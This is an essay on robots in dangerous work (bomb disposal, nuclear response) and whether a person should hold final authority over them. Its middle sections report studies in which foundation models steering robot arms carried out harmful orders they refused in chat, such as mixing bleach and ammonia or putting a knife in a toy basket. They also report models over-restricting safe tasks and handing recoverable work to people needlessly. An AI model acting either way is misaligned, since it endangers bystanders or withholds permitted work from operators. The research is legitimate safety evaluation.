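# Robots in Hazardous Work and the Case for Human Final Authority

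## Presence, control and final authority in dangerous work

Robots have worked in places too dangerous for people since the 1940s, when nuclear laboratories began handling radioactive material with mechanical arms. Police forces and armies now use them on suspected bombs, nuclear operators use them in damaged reactors, and rescue teams use them in collapsed buildings. In most of these jobs a person still steers the robot or at least watches it. As robots become able to choose more of their own actions, people disagree about how much they should be allowed to decide. Some think a person must make the final decision wherever a mistake can be fatal. Others put the duty to get workers out of danger first, and a third group thinks a machine should sometimes be able to overrule a person. These views are largely about different things, but using a word like "control" for all of them hides the difference.

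Suppose builders uncover an unexploded bomb beside a hospital. The police clear the streets and the staff move most of the patients, but some depend on machines that can't be moved outside, and a surgeon is halfway through an operation. The bomb-disposal team has a robot that can reach the bomb and cut its fuse, but the cut could set the bomb off. Waiting would let the staff move a few more people every hour, but the fuse is old and may be failing, so the bomb could also go off during the delay. A person or a machine has to decide whether to cut now or wait.

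In this case, the worker is the technician who would otherwise kneel beside the bomb. The operator is the person who directs or supervises the robot, perhaps from behind a blast wall. The patients and nurses are third parties because the task can harm them even though they have no part in it.

### Hazardous work and exposure

Robotics researchers often justify their machines with the phrase "dull, dirty, and dangerous" but seldom explain it. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 919 papers from 1980 to 2024 that use the phrase. Only 25 defined any of its terms, and 80 named a specific job. Drawing on social science, Nakajima and colleagues define dangerous work as occupations or tasks that result in injury or risk of harm. Hazardous work has nearly the same meaning here, except that the risk must be of serious harm.

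Statisticians measure how dangerous a job is in two main ways. They count injuries, usually per 10,000 workers, or they build a job exposure matrix, a table showing how strongly each risk factor affects each job. Both methods have flaws. By some estimates that Nakajima and colleagues cite, official databases miss up to 70% of occupational injuries, partly because workers fear reporting them or cannot afford to take the time off that would make an injury count. Rates for small trades also vary widely from year to year. Elephant trainers have an extremely high death rate in a year when a few of them die, but in most years none do. Bomb disposal is also a small trade, so a single year's figures would be a poor guide to its danger.

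Exposure here means a worker's physical presence where the hazard can reach them. This is narrower than its meaning in those matrices, which also cover hazards such as heavy job demands. A robot can eliminate a technician's exposure to the bomb while the job remains frightening. The robot does not by itself protect the patients, who are still as close to the bomb as before.

### Remote operation, supervised autonomy and full autonomy

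In remote operation, a person makes the decisions and steers the robot from a safe place. Raymond Goertz, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, built the machines that later designs followed. Sheridan dates them to about 1945 in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*. Tapes and cables carried the operator's movements into a "hot cell", a shielded room for radioactive material. Electric and hydraulic drives soon replaced the cables, and closed-circuit television then let the operator sit at any distance.

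Goertz's *Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment* explains that an arm for general handling needs seven motions: three to move an object through space, three to turn it and one to grip it. His solution was to pair the working arm with a similar arm in the operator's hands, so that each followed the other. The operator could therefore feel when the far arm met resistance, which mattered because Goertz thought of manipulation as a series of collisions that somebody had to keep gentle. He described the whole system as "the slave of the human operator".

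This kind of safety made the work slower. A speaker at the same meeting had said that remote handling with one of these arms, the Model 8, took six to ten times as long as working by hand. Goertz thought even that was optimistic, because the comparison included only jobs the arm could do. Those figures describe early equipment and are little evidence of how fast a modern bomb-disposal robot works. But a robot that is slower than a technician still presents the same tradeoff, because it keeps the technician safer while the patients may spend longer next to a live bomb.

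Under supervised autonomy, the robot chooses its own actions while an operator watches and can intervene. The engineer Sheridan calls the remote version telerobotics, in which a person gives a computer goals, constraints and plans, and the machine carries out the task using its own sensors. An early working example was SUPERMAN, a computer-controlled arm. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan gave the operator the unpredictable parts of a task and the machine the well-defined ones.

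Taking a nut off a bolt shows how that worked. The operator guided the arm to the nut and started a stored program. The arm gripped the nut, turned it through half a circle and tugged. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the nut was still on its thread, so the arm let go and turned it again. If not, the nut was free, and another program could put it in a box. The machine made this very small decision after each turn without anyone's approval.

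A fully autonomous robot selects and carries out its actions with no operator watching who could step in. The clearest early example is the factory robot. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Detailed History*, George Devol combined the arm of a remote manipulator with the programmability of automatic machine tools in 1954, and the first such robots went into a General Motors plant in 1961. These robots were autonomous only in a weak sense, because they repeated a sequence that engineers had chosen beforehand. A robot that inspected a bomb, weighed the risks and cut the fuse without being told to would be autonomous in a much stronger sense.

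### Who is in danger, who decides and who answers

In these arrangements, a person's distance from the danger can vary separately from their control over decisions. Sheridan notes that a supervised machine need not be remote, since its supervisor can stand next to it. The arrangements therefore fall into four cases, according to whether the person is present and whether they have the power to choose the next action.

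| | A person chooses the action | A machine chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Person within reach of the hazard** | A technician cuts the fuse by hand | A worker stands beside an automatic machine |
| **Person out of reach** | An operator steers a robot by remote operation | A robot works alone in a sealed area |

The lower left cell matters most for the dispute. An operator behind a blast wall is absent but still decides, so taking workers out of danger does not by itself require anyone to give up final authority. The upper right cell is troubling because a machine's next movement determines whether the worker there is harmed. The hospital patients are in a similar position whichever way the team works, because they are within reach of the bomb and make none of the decisions.

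The table leaves out who answers for the result, meaning who must explain it and take the blame or the penalty. That could be the operator, the commander who sent the robot, the manufacturer, or several of them together. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine made the decision and no person can fairly be held responsible. It is also common for people to answer for a process they have little part in. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) reported that automation had created more and more jobs in which operators have very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) warned that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. She described the classic approach as leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, which the machine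 cannot manage.

### The powers to start, to stop and to override

Final authority is the power to make a decision that no other person or system involved in the task can reverse at the time. It is easier to analyze in parts. One party may have the authority to start a dangerous action, another to stop it, and another to override, or cancel, someone else's decision.

Ordinary machinery already separates the powers to start, stop and take over the work. A worker beside a factory robot may have a stop button but no way to start the robot. A safety-gate switch that cuts the power when someone walks in can only stop the robot. SUPERMAN's operator had all three powers. One button started the program, another froze the arm until the operator signalled again, and pulling on the control handle took control back from the computer. Because the operator's arm and the working arm could be in different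 positions at that moment, the designers had to build in a separate takeover stage to align them.

Designers can usually grant the power to stop a machine more freely than the power to start it, because a halted machine tends to be harmless. The bomb is an exception, because stopping the robot means choosing to wait, and waiting may kill the patients as surely as a bad cut. The power to override also has a time limit here, since anyone with the right authority can cancel a decision to cut, but only until the blade closes. And when the only options are to cut or to wait, the power to override a decision to wait is in effect the power to start the cut.

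Suppose that only the operator may order the robot to cut a fuse, but the robot halts on its own if its blade meets unexpected resistance. If the operator can override the halt, the operator still has final authority. If the operator cannot, the robot has final authority over one outcome, leaving the fuse uncut, although it can never begin a cut. The requirement that "a human must be in control" does not specify whether the operator must be able to override the halt.

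### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Four terms from human-factors engineering, the study of how people and machines work together, are useful for checking such a design. Ability is having the skill or means, including tools and time, to perceive a situation, choose an adequate action and carry it out. Authority is what a party is allowed to do. Control is actually steering events, and a party with both the ability and the authority to act may still do nothing. Responsibility is both a duty that someone assigns beforehand and a judgement that others make afterwards.

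The four should be consistent with one another, and the core of the rule fits on a line:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be held responsible only for what they had the authority to affect, and given authority only over what they are able to handle. An operator who must sign for the robot's cut but cannot halt it is responsible for something outside their authority. An operator who has two seconds to veto the cut, over a video link that lags by three, has authority they cannot use, because the time for a veto runs out before they see what is happening. Control can also be lost in a handover. If the robot's software has handed the job of holding a bomb steady back to the operator, but the operator believes the robot is still doing it, nobody is holding the bomb.

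Researchers met both problems in HAVEit, a European project on highly automated cars. To prevent a dropped handover, the car gave up control only when it had clear signs that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel and pressure on a pedal. Assigning authority was harder. In normal driving, the car could only propose a change in who was driving, and the driver decided. The car could take over by itself in an emergency that was assumed to be too sudden for the driver to handle, but even then the driver could take back control. The designers knew this broke their own rule but accepted it because the law at the time required that drivers could always override the car.

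So a person's final authority can conflict with a consistent design. If the robot can better judge when to cut, the rule seems to count against a human veto. That conclusion depends on comparing the abilities of people and machines, and people have disputed for more than sixty years whether such a comparison is possible.

### From the Fitts list to levels of automation

The psychologist Paul Fitts edited a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control that listed people as better at improvising, inductive reasoning and judgement, and machines as better at speed, force, repetition and deductive reasoning. Taken literally, the list implies that designers should give each function to whichever side performs it better, but its compilers warned that they could not foresee what machines would later be able to do. Several of its eleven statements have aged badly, but engineers still cite the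 list, and de Winter and Dodou (2011) set out to explain why in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*.

In 1963, Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in the list but objected to the idea behind it. He argued that once a designer describes a human task in the terms used for machines, someone can in principle build a machine to do it better, and the person drops out of the design. He considered people and machines complementary rather than comparable, so he thought the designer should ask how each can make up for what the other lacks. De Winter and Dodou reply that this gives no explicit answer to whether a particular function should be automated. Similarly, the bomb team could accept that the operator and the robot complement each other and still not know whose judgement should decide the cut. The list does not resolve this either, because it only ranks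 abilities, and such a ranking determines who has authority only if one already accepts that the abler party should decide.

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) later addressed how much of a single decision to hand over to a computer. It dealt with underwater work, another job in which a remote arm could keep a diver out of danger. Its scale of automation has ten levels, ranging from the person making every choice to the computer deciding whether to do the job, doing it, and deciding whether to tell anyone.

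Most of the argument about the bomb concerns the middle of the scale. At the fifth level, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves, while at the sixth it tells the person in advance and goes ahead unless the person stops it. The operator, screen, robot and view of the fuse might be the same at both levels. But if the operator hesitates, or the link from the screen to the robot fails, the robot waits at the fifth level and cuts at the sixth.

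## The argument from human judgement

Whether the bomb robot should wait or cut when its operator hesitates depends partly on how far its designers trust its judgement. Many people would make it wait, because the operator might notice something about the bomb or the hospital that no programmer thought of. Their argument has four steps:

1. Dangerous sites produce situations that nobody planned for.
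2. Handling those situations takes judgement about the context and about competing aims.
3. People have this judgement and robots lack it.
4. Therefore people should make the decision whenever an error can kill.

Judgement here means more than knowing rules. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the roboticist George Pappas gives the simple example of a robot pouring hot water, which has to look at what is in the room first so that the water goes into a mug and not onto someone's hand. The bomb team could face a harder case if the robot's camera showed, beside the fuse, a pipe that isn't on the building plans and might carry oxygen to the wards. The operator would have to guess what the pipe is, find someone who knows, decide whether there is time to ask, and weigh the surgeon's patient against everyone else in the building, none of which would be covered by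 instructions for cutting fuses.

The conclusion goes further than the premises support. Many fatal errors happen in situations that designers did foresee. Some table saws stop their blades on contact with skin, and nobody wants them to wait for a person's approval first. The premises support human authority only where a situation departs from the plan, and somebody has to notice the departure. An operator who isn't watching closely will depend on the robot to notice it and call for help. So how well robots recognise danger matters even if people keep final authority.

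### Murphy and Woods's three laws

In 2009 Robin Murphy, who studies rescue robots at Texas A&M University, and David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, proposed a replacement for Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Asimov's fictional robots must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. Murphy and Woods objected that this makes the robot responsible for safety, although real robots could not reliably recognise people or interpret a scene. Their own laws start with the people who build and use the machine:

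- A person may not deploy a robot unless the people and the robot, as one working system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
- A robot must respond to people as their roles require. A bomb robot would obey its operator and ignore a hacker.
- A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can transfer control smoothly to others and that the first two laws still hold.

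A transfer of control is smooth if the person taking over knows what is happening and someone is always in control. In *Science Fiction's Robotics Laws Need Reality Check*, Hsu reports Murphy's view that real transfers keep going wrong. Murphy had watched operators run into trouble with robots and drones at Disaster City, a training ground for rescuers at Texas A&M, partly because people did not know what their robots could do.

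Murphy and Woods preferred the way NASA handles its space probes. Mission controllers give a probe more freedom while conditions are safe and familiar, and Woods told Hsu that "when unusual things happen, they restrict the envelope of autonomy." Murphy contrasted this with "closed world" design, in which programmers assume their model of the world is complete. She thought closed-world design worked only where the robot's options were limited.

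NASA's practice doesn't overreach as the four-step argument does, because people take back control when a situation becomes strange, not merely because it is dangerous. But the practice depends on having time to decide, which a bomb team may lack. A rover on Mars can often stand still while scientists work out what to do, whereas the old fuse beside the hospital may fail while the operator is thinking.

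Murphy and Woods accepted that a person need not always be able to overrule the machine. When reaction times are very short, for example, a pilot may not be allowed to override software that keeps an aircraft within its limits. They also wanted robots to have reflexes, such as software that stops them from driving into an obstacle without an explicit order. In their scheme, people answer for the whole system, while authority within it passes to the person or machine better placed to act. This is close to the engineers' rule that authority should not exceed ability, and it gives only limited support to the claim that people should decide whenever an error can kill.

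### Pasquale's rule and dangerous work

The first rule in the law professor Frank Pasquale's *The New Laws of Robotics* (2020) is that robots and AI should complement professionals, not replace them, because meaningful work matters to people's self-worth and to how communities govern themselves. However, he would have machines take over dangerous or degrading work, as long as the people now doing it receive fair pay and a route into other roles.

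This exception greatly weakens the rule for hazardous work. On a plain reading, bomb disposal, mining and nuclear clean-up are the jobs that Pasquale would hand to machines. Yet a bomb technician is a skilled professional, so the rule and its exception conflict. One way to reconcile them is to have the robot replace the technician's hands at the bomb but complement the technician's judgement, as remote operation already does. Pasquale does not draw this distinction.

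The interview *Automation of Labor, Labor of Automation* gives the reconciliation some support. In it, Pasquale and Vaheesan discuss what it would look like for workers in fields such as mining to unionise, professionalise and demand a greater say in how their industries adopt technology. A say over which machines go underground is different from a veto over a machine's next action, but miners can have that say in advance, when there is time to think.

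Pasquale also tells Vaheesan that no robot is close to as competent as the median teacher. Even if robots advance, he expects teachers to stand between students and educational AI, much as doctors do between patients and prescription drugs. So his case for professionals rests partly on what machines can't yet do and partly on teachers knowing their students personally. The second reason is weaker in bomb disposal, where the technician may never have met the patients.

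### Improvising at Fukushima Daini

On 11 March 2011, the tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant also flooded Fukushima Daini, a second plant a few miles down the coast. Daini's four reactors had shut down, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and the flood had disabled the cooling systems for three of the reactors. Gulati, Casto and Krontiris (2014) reconstructed the response in *How the Other Fukushima Plant Survived*.

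The site superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, first sent teams out on foot to find out what still worked, although aftershocks were continuing and another wave could have come. The site still had power, but far from the pumps that needed it. About 200 workers laid some nine kilometres of heavy cable, largely by hand, in little more than a day. Masuda had given priority to Unit 2, but while they worked, pressure in Unit 1 began to rise faster, so he redirected the crews there. All four reactors were cold and stable by 15 March.

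The staff had no procedure for this. They had to find a usable source of power, invent a way to connect it, and change their priorities when the readings changed. This is good evidence that people can handle a situation nobody planned for, but it doesn't show how often they succeed. Daini had kept one outside power line and its control-room instruments. At Daiichi, which had lost nearly all its power, workers also improvised, connecting car batteries to instruments that had lost power, but three reactors still melted down. The case also doesn't show whether people would do better than robots, since no robot attempted the same job.

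Daini also shows that judgement can be partly separated from exposure to danger. Masuda made his main decisions in an emergency centre, using reports and instrument readings, while the crews outside faced the danger. With capable enough robots, he might have directed the same repair without sending anyone out. But some of his information came from people who had walked the site and could notice things nobody had asked them to look for.

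### A model that knows the danger and acts anyway

When robots repeated fixed programs, it was easy to say that they lacked judgement. Engineers now use foundation models, which are large AI models with broad training, to control robot arms. The models in these experiments can interpret images, answer questions and choose movements without special training for the task. Their training includes a great deal of information about danger, and the question is whether they use it when choosing movements.

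Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a cheap robot arm. A control program sent the model camera images and an instruction, carried out the movement the model chose, and then prompted it for the next one. Grover gave the model three harmful instructions, five times each: to put vitamin tablets in a children's snack bowl, chocolate on a cat's platter, and a knife in a toy basket. The model attempted the harmful act in all 15 trials without refusing.

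It completed only four, three with the vitamins and one with the chocolate. The other 11 failed because the model handled the arm badly. The control program let the model give up, but whenever it did, it cited a problem with manipulation and never the hazard. A better arm or a more dexterous model would probably have done more harm.

Grover then took the camera images from the start of each trial and asked the same model whether it would carry out the instruction. The model declined all 15 times, naming the danger each time, and accepted all 15 harmless instructions, such as putting the knife on a cutting board. A careful person could at best have matched this score on such obvious hazards.

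In its recorded reasoning while acting, by contrast, the model mentioned the harm only three times across 464 requests for a movement. In one trial it planned to make sure no cats were around but never checked. Almost all its caution concerned the arm's motion, such as lifting the gripper so the blade would not drag.

Grover suspects that the control program caused the gap, because it prompted the model to work toward the user's goal but not to consider whether the goal was acceptable. His experiment can't confirm this, because he did not vary the program or try adding a safety reminder to it. He also tested the safety question only on recorded images, not as a check on a moving robot. With 15 trials, his 95% interval for the model's true refusal rate while acting runs from 0 to 20%. The experiment used one model, one control program and one robot arm, so it shows that the gap exists but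 not how large it usually is.

A larger study found a similar gap in other models. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven models five dangerous instructions. One was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", with a baby doll lying beside the loaf. Another was to put a can of compressed air on a burner. The others involved a screwdriver and a toaster, a lithium power bank and a pot of water, and ammonia and bleach. The researchers kept the models and instructions the same and changed only how each model answered or acted, with these results in text and simulation:

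| What the model did | Dangerous instructions refused |
|---|---|
| Answered a user who asked for step-by-step directions | 73% |
| Wrote a plan after being told that it controlled a robot | 84% |
| Wrote a program to move the robot | 25% |
| Saw camera images and chose gripper positions | 19% |
| Did the same with a list of the objects | 18% |
| Saw camera images and chose joint angles | 19% |

On a physical robot, six models that controlled the gripper refused 18% of 612 trials, while three that controlled the joints refused 41% of 252. In simulation, telling a model what the objects were made almost no difference, so failure to recognise the objects can't be the whole explanation.

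Sun and colleagues read the records of the physical trials and found failures at several stages. Most often the model misidentified the object. Two models described the doll as a bag. In other trials the model identified the object but did not work out what would happen to it. Models followed the burner instruction in 174 runs and never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cited those dangers in text. Claude Fable 5.1 read the bleach and ammonia labels in 21 trials and still tried to mix the liquids in 18 of them. The models also rarely reconsidered after starting a task, and only 12 of 214 safety refusals came partway through.

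These results also suggest that asking first, as Grover did, would catch fewer hazards when the danger is less obvious. Sun and colleagues found that models writing a plan in text refused in 51 of 70 samples for the can on the burner and 53 of 70 for the screwdriver in the toaster. Those models weren't asked directly whether to proceed, so the two experiments aren't strictly comparable.

Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Inspect Robots*, ran four of the same instructions on the same kind of robot. Except for stabbing the doll, no model refused any task more than 5% of the time. The two teams share several members, so their findings are not independent confirmation. Leet and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra refused to stab the doll in most trials, but Grover quotes an earlier report from the same project in which that model stabbed it in 17 of 20 trials. This conflict is unexplained.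 The low refusal rates for the other tasks are more consistent.

This evidence supports the claim that robots lack reliable judgement, but it supports less strongly the conclusion that people should decide. In every trial, a person had given the dangerous order, so a system that left the decision with that person would have done the harm too. The experiments show that dangerous instructions need some check, which could come from a second person or from the robot.

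### Knowing when to call a person

Refusing is often the wrong response in hazardous work. A bomb-disposal robot that refused every dangerous instruction would be useless, so it has to tell when to proceed, when to take precautions and when to ask for help. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models make these choices. It gives them 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images, set in homes, workplaces, industrial sites and public places. For each task, a model must proceed, refuse, ask a question or proceed with precautions. In the sequences, it can also recover from a failure on its own or call a person. To pass, it must choose the right response, identify the hazard and propose a workable next action.

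Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences, but it was often too cautious, restricting 49.2% of the safe single-image tasks. Other models recognised dangers but handled them badly. When GPT-6 Astra correctly decided to take precautions in a sequence and identified the risk, its proposed handling still failed 27.1% of the time.

The results on when models call a person are directly relevant to Murphy and Woods's idea of smooth transfer. Claude Opus 5.5 handed over 22.2% of the sequences from which the robot could have recovered alone, and failed to call a person in about 9% of those that needed one. An open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, tried to recover by itself in 84.9% of the cases that needed a person. If a design relies on the robot to call for help when it needs it, some necessary calls will never reach the operator.

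Training can reduce one of these errors while increasing the other. After Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 examples, it no longer tried to recover alone when it needed a person, but the share of recoverable cases that it handed over rose from 7.1% to 55.6%. On a real site, so many unnecessary calls could slow the work and lead the operator to approve requests without much thought.

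The same study allows a rough comparison with people. Three experts labelled 320 of the tasks without seeing the reference answers, and their majority chose the reference response in 94.0% of the single-image cases and 91.7% of the sequences. The best of the models that the researchers had not trained themselves chose it in about 73% of each. The small model they had trained reached 79.0% on single images but only 53.3% on sequences. The comparison favours the experts, because other specialists in the same field had reviewed the reference answers and because a majority of three is more reliable than one person. The experts also worked at a desk with AI-generated pictures, and an operator with a poor video link and a failing fuse might do much worse.

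Models do better when someone describes the scene for them. *CAPSafe* (2026), a test that uses simulated households, gives models written details of each situation and reports that strong models then detect unsafe actions accurately. A robot in a collapsed building would not have such a description. Laboratories can be just as hard to assess. *LABSHIELD* (2026) describes their hazards as frequent, typically irreversible and often hard to see, as with transparent glassware.

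Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025), working at NASA and the University of Michigan, obtained one of the better results on physical robots in *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*. They had people and a chatbot search together for gaps in a robot's model of its surroundings, then used the findings to train its responses to hazards. The robots completed the task safely in 10 of 12 trials, including all seven in a mock lunar habitat. One robot stopped when an astronaut entered its workspace and asked for help when a sample fell out of reach. Both failures occurred because changes in lighting caused errors in a colour detector. Whenever the robots detected a hazard, they dealt with it correctly.

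Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* makes a similar claim for a newer model, stating that it halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear. This is the company's account of its own product, and every designer expects the hazard of a person walking into the workspace. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that its researchers stopped testing GPT-6 Astra on physical robots after repeated unsafe or unreasonable movements, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. Based on the trials the researchers kept, the paper suggests that the model understood its tasks more reliably than it carried them out safely.

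Robots can match people on obvious hazards that somebody has asked them about, but they are much less reliable when they have to notice a hazard themselves during a task. This weakness justifies keeping a person in charge of the hospital bomb today, but it doesn't show that better engineering couldn't correct it.

### If robots improve

The main objection is that the argument depends on what robots can't do now. If a robot learned to recognise danger and weigh competing aims as well as an experienced technician, the argument would no longer be a reason to leave the decision to the technician. Part of the original case already no longer holds for this reason. In 2009 Murphy and Woods listed understanding open-ended language among the things robots could not do, but the models in these experiments do it routinely.

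Physical skill is also improving fast. Leet and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on four manipulation tasks. Judgement about danger has improved less evenly. Cui and colleagues found that three successive OpenAI models scored 48.5%, 50.3% and 55.8% on single images, but 60.9%, 57.4% and 57.2% on sequences of images. Clumsiness prevented most of the harm in Grover's trials, so a robot that becomes more dexterous without becoming a better judge of danger is more dangerous.

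Defenders of the argument reply that good test results don't show how a robot will handle a situation nobody foresaw, since nobody could have included it in the tests. Developers recognise the difficulty. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes the commonsense constraints on a robot among people as innumerable and "long-tail", meaning that many of them rarely come up. Sheetz and colleagues say that their method does not by itself solve the problem of "unknown unknowns", although it gives a team more chances to find them.

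This is a good reason to distrust a high score on familiar hazards, but it applies to people as well. Nobody had tested the Daini staff on laying nine kilometres of cable after a tsunami. We trust people to handle surprises because they have handled others, and a robot could in principle build up a similar record. If defenders dismissed every such record because the next surprise might be different, no evidence could count against their view, and the same reasoning would leave them no evidence for trusting people.

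The remaining part of the reply is a claim about how people and robots fail. People bring a lifetime of ordinary experience to a strange situation and may realise that something is wrong even when they can't say what. A foundation model has also absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but the robot trials show that it may not use this knowledge unless somebody asks the right question. In an unforeseen situation, nobody may know which question to ask. Whether this weakness will persist is an empirical matter.

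### Testing robots on surprises

A fair test would use emergencies that neither the robot's developers nor its operators had seen. An independent group could design them at a full-scale training site such as Disaster City and retire each one after use, so that nobody could train on it. Experienced crews, robots acting alone, and robots under an operator with final authority would face the same emergencies with the same time limits. The judges would have to count needless halts and calls for help as well as dangerous actions, since delays can also kill people. Current benchmarks cover parts of this. For example, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced one that measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands and asks for human help when it is uncertain.

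The number of trials would have to be large, because a fatal error may be rare and still matter. If a robot has a probability *p* of making a fatal error in each independent trial, its chance of getting through *n* trials without one is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a robot completes *n* trials without a fatal error, the 95% upper confidence limit on its fatal error rate is roughly 3/*n*. A perfect record over 15 trials would still be compatible with a fatal error in almost one trial in five. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without a fatal error. The estimated rate would hold in the field only if the surprises there resembled those in the test, so evaluators would also need records of unplanned events on real sites.

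The results could also differ between jobs. Robots might match experienced crews in a mapped nuclear plant long before they did in a collapsed building, and the case for human judgement would then no longer apply to the plant but would still apply to the building. If robots handled surprises as well as people in every kind of hazardous work, anyone who still wanted a person to decide would need a reason other than skill.

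## The argument from responsibility and respect for life

Even if the bomb robot had passed every test and judged fuses, pipes and wards better than any technician, there would still be two reasons to leave the decision to cut to a person. One is that somebody should have to answer for a death, and a robot can't. The other is that anyone who decides to risk a life should understand what it means to lose one. Philosophers developed both arguments mainly in the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Parts of each argument may not apply to bomb robots, because they are used to save people rather than kill them.

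### The responsibility gap

The term comes from Matthias's 2004 article *The responsibility gap*. Matthias starts from the idea that we can fairly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the user by explaining what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is therefore responsible for the fire. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode in normal use.

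Machines that learn while they work upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses those records to choose later routes. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not steer it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it had gathered since landing. More careful programming would not prevent every such error, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. A person can't always supervise it either, because it may react too fast or have information that the person lacks.

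Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. It has not mistaken them for anyone else. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers who could answer for the deaths:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. It can also make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged, so Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do.
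- The officer who launched it took a known risk, like an officer who fires a shell that may land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison gets weaker as the weapon chooses more of its own targets.
- The aircraft could be responsible only if someone could punish it. Sparrow thinks that would require it to suffer in a way that made us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent.

He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders don't fully control them but are too immature to be held responsible.

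The full argument goes like this:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if nobody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. People can fairly answer only for what they could control.
3. Designers and commanders don't control what a sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses to do.
4. The weapon itself can't answer for anything.
5. Therefore it is wrong to fight with such weapons.

Matthias did not draw this conclusion. He thought that society could no longer do without learning machines and that moral practice and the law would have to adapt.

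Sparrow accepts that having a person approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while. But he expects armies to drop the requirement because battles are getting faster and an enemy can jam the link to the operator. He also points out that the problem can remain even when a person approves the attack. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft because a computer has marked it as hostile is relying on the computer's judgement. The bomb operator would be in the same position if she approved the cut because the robot had identified the fuse as a safe type.

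### Deaths that nobody intends

The first premise is much weaker outside war. Sparrow bases it on the respect we owe to enemies we set out to kill, and says that if nobody answers for their deaths we treat them "like vermin". A bomb team does not set out to kill anyone. If a mine roof collapses despite careful inspection and nobody is to blame, few people conclude for that reason that the mine should never have opened. Sparrow accepts that some accidents in war are nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

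If the robot's cut killed a patient, the family might want an explanation, compensation, changes to stop it happening again, and punishment for whoever was at fault. Only punishment requires someone to be at fault, since investigators can explain a death that was nobody's fault and an employer can pay compensation for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that some kinds of legal liability require only fairly simple causal control over events, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If nobody did anything wrong, nobody has escaped deserved punishment, even though the family has lost someone.

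The demand that a person answer for harm has little force when a robot's gripper slips, but much more when a robot's decision trades one person's safety for another's. Cutting while the surgeon is still operating puts that patient at risk for the sake of everyone else in the building. If the patient dies, the family can reasonably ask why the team chose that risk. Saying that the software weighed the options would not answer their question unless some person could explain and defend how it weighed them.

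### Who else could answer

Many critics think there are already enough people to hold responsible. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must answer for everything done in a military conflict, but suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machine does. The head of the bomb squad could do this before the robot went in, which would settle who has to explain the result, pay for it or resign. It is harder to see how signing could make someone blameworthy for a mistake they couldn't have foreseen. The promise would also mean little if a superior had ordered them to sign.

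In *Designing robots that do no harm*, Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) place responsibility on the decision to use the robot. Under their Partnership Principle, which they apply to robots in health care and rescue, people may work with an autonomous robot only if they know or reasonably believe that it won't violate their own moral, professional or legal obligations. Hutler and colleagues don't claim that this holds everywhere, and they exempt small harms, such as a robot vacuum cleaner bumping someone's toe. But by their principle, a commander who sent in the bomb robot without finding out how it treats patients would already have done wrong, even if the cut went well.

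This answers much of Matthias's argument. The commander can't predict each choice the robot will make, but she controls whether to use it and can find out how often it goes wrong. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without a proper warning of its dangers, although he treats that as a separate issue. A gap in responsibility would remain if the commander had checked everything she reasonably could and the robot still made an unforeseeable error. That looks much like an ordinary accident, such as a certified surgical instrument breaking in a careful surgeon's hand.

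A more practical worry is that too many people share the responsibility, so each can blame the others. Hedlund (2020), in *När maskiner fattar beslut* ("When machines make decisions"), asks whether the supposed gap is really blurred responsibility, which society has to divide among developers, programmers, distributors, users and policymakers. Good records and an agreement made beforehand would help, and neither requires a person to approve every cut.

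### Whether a gap could be welcome

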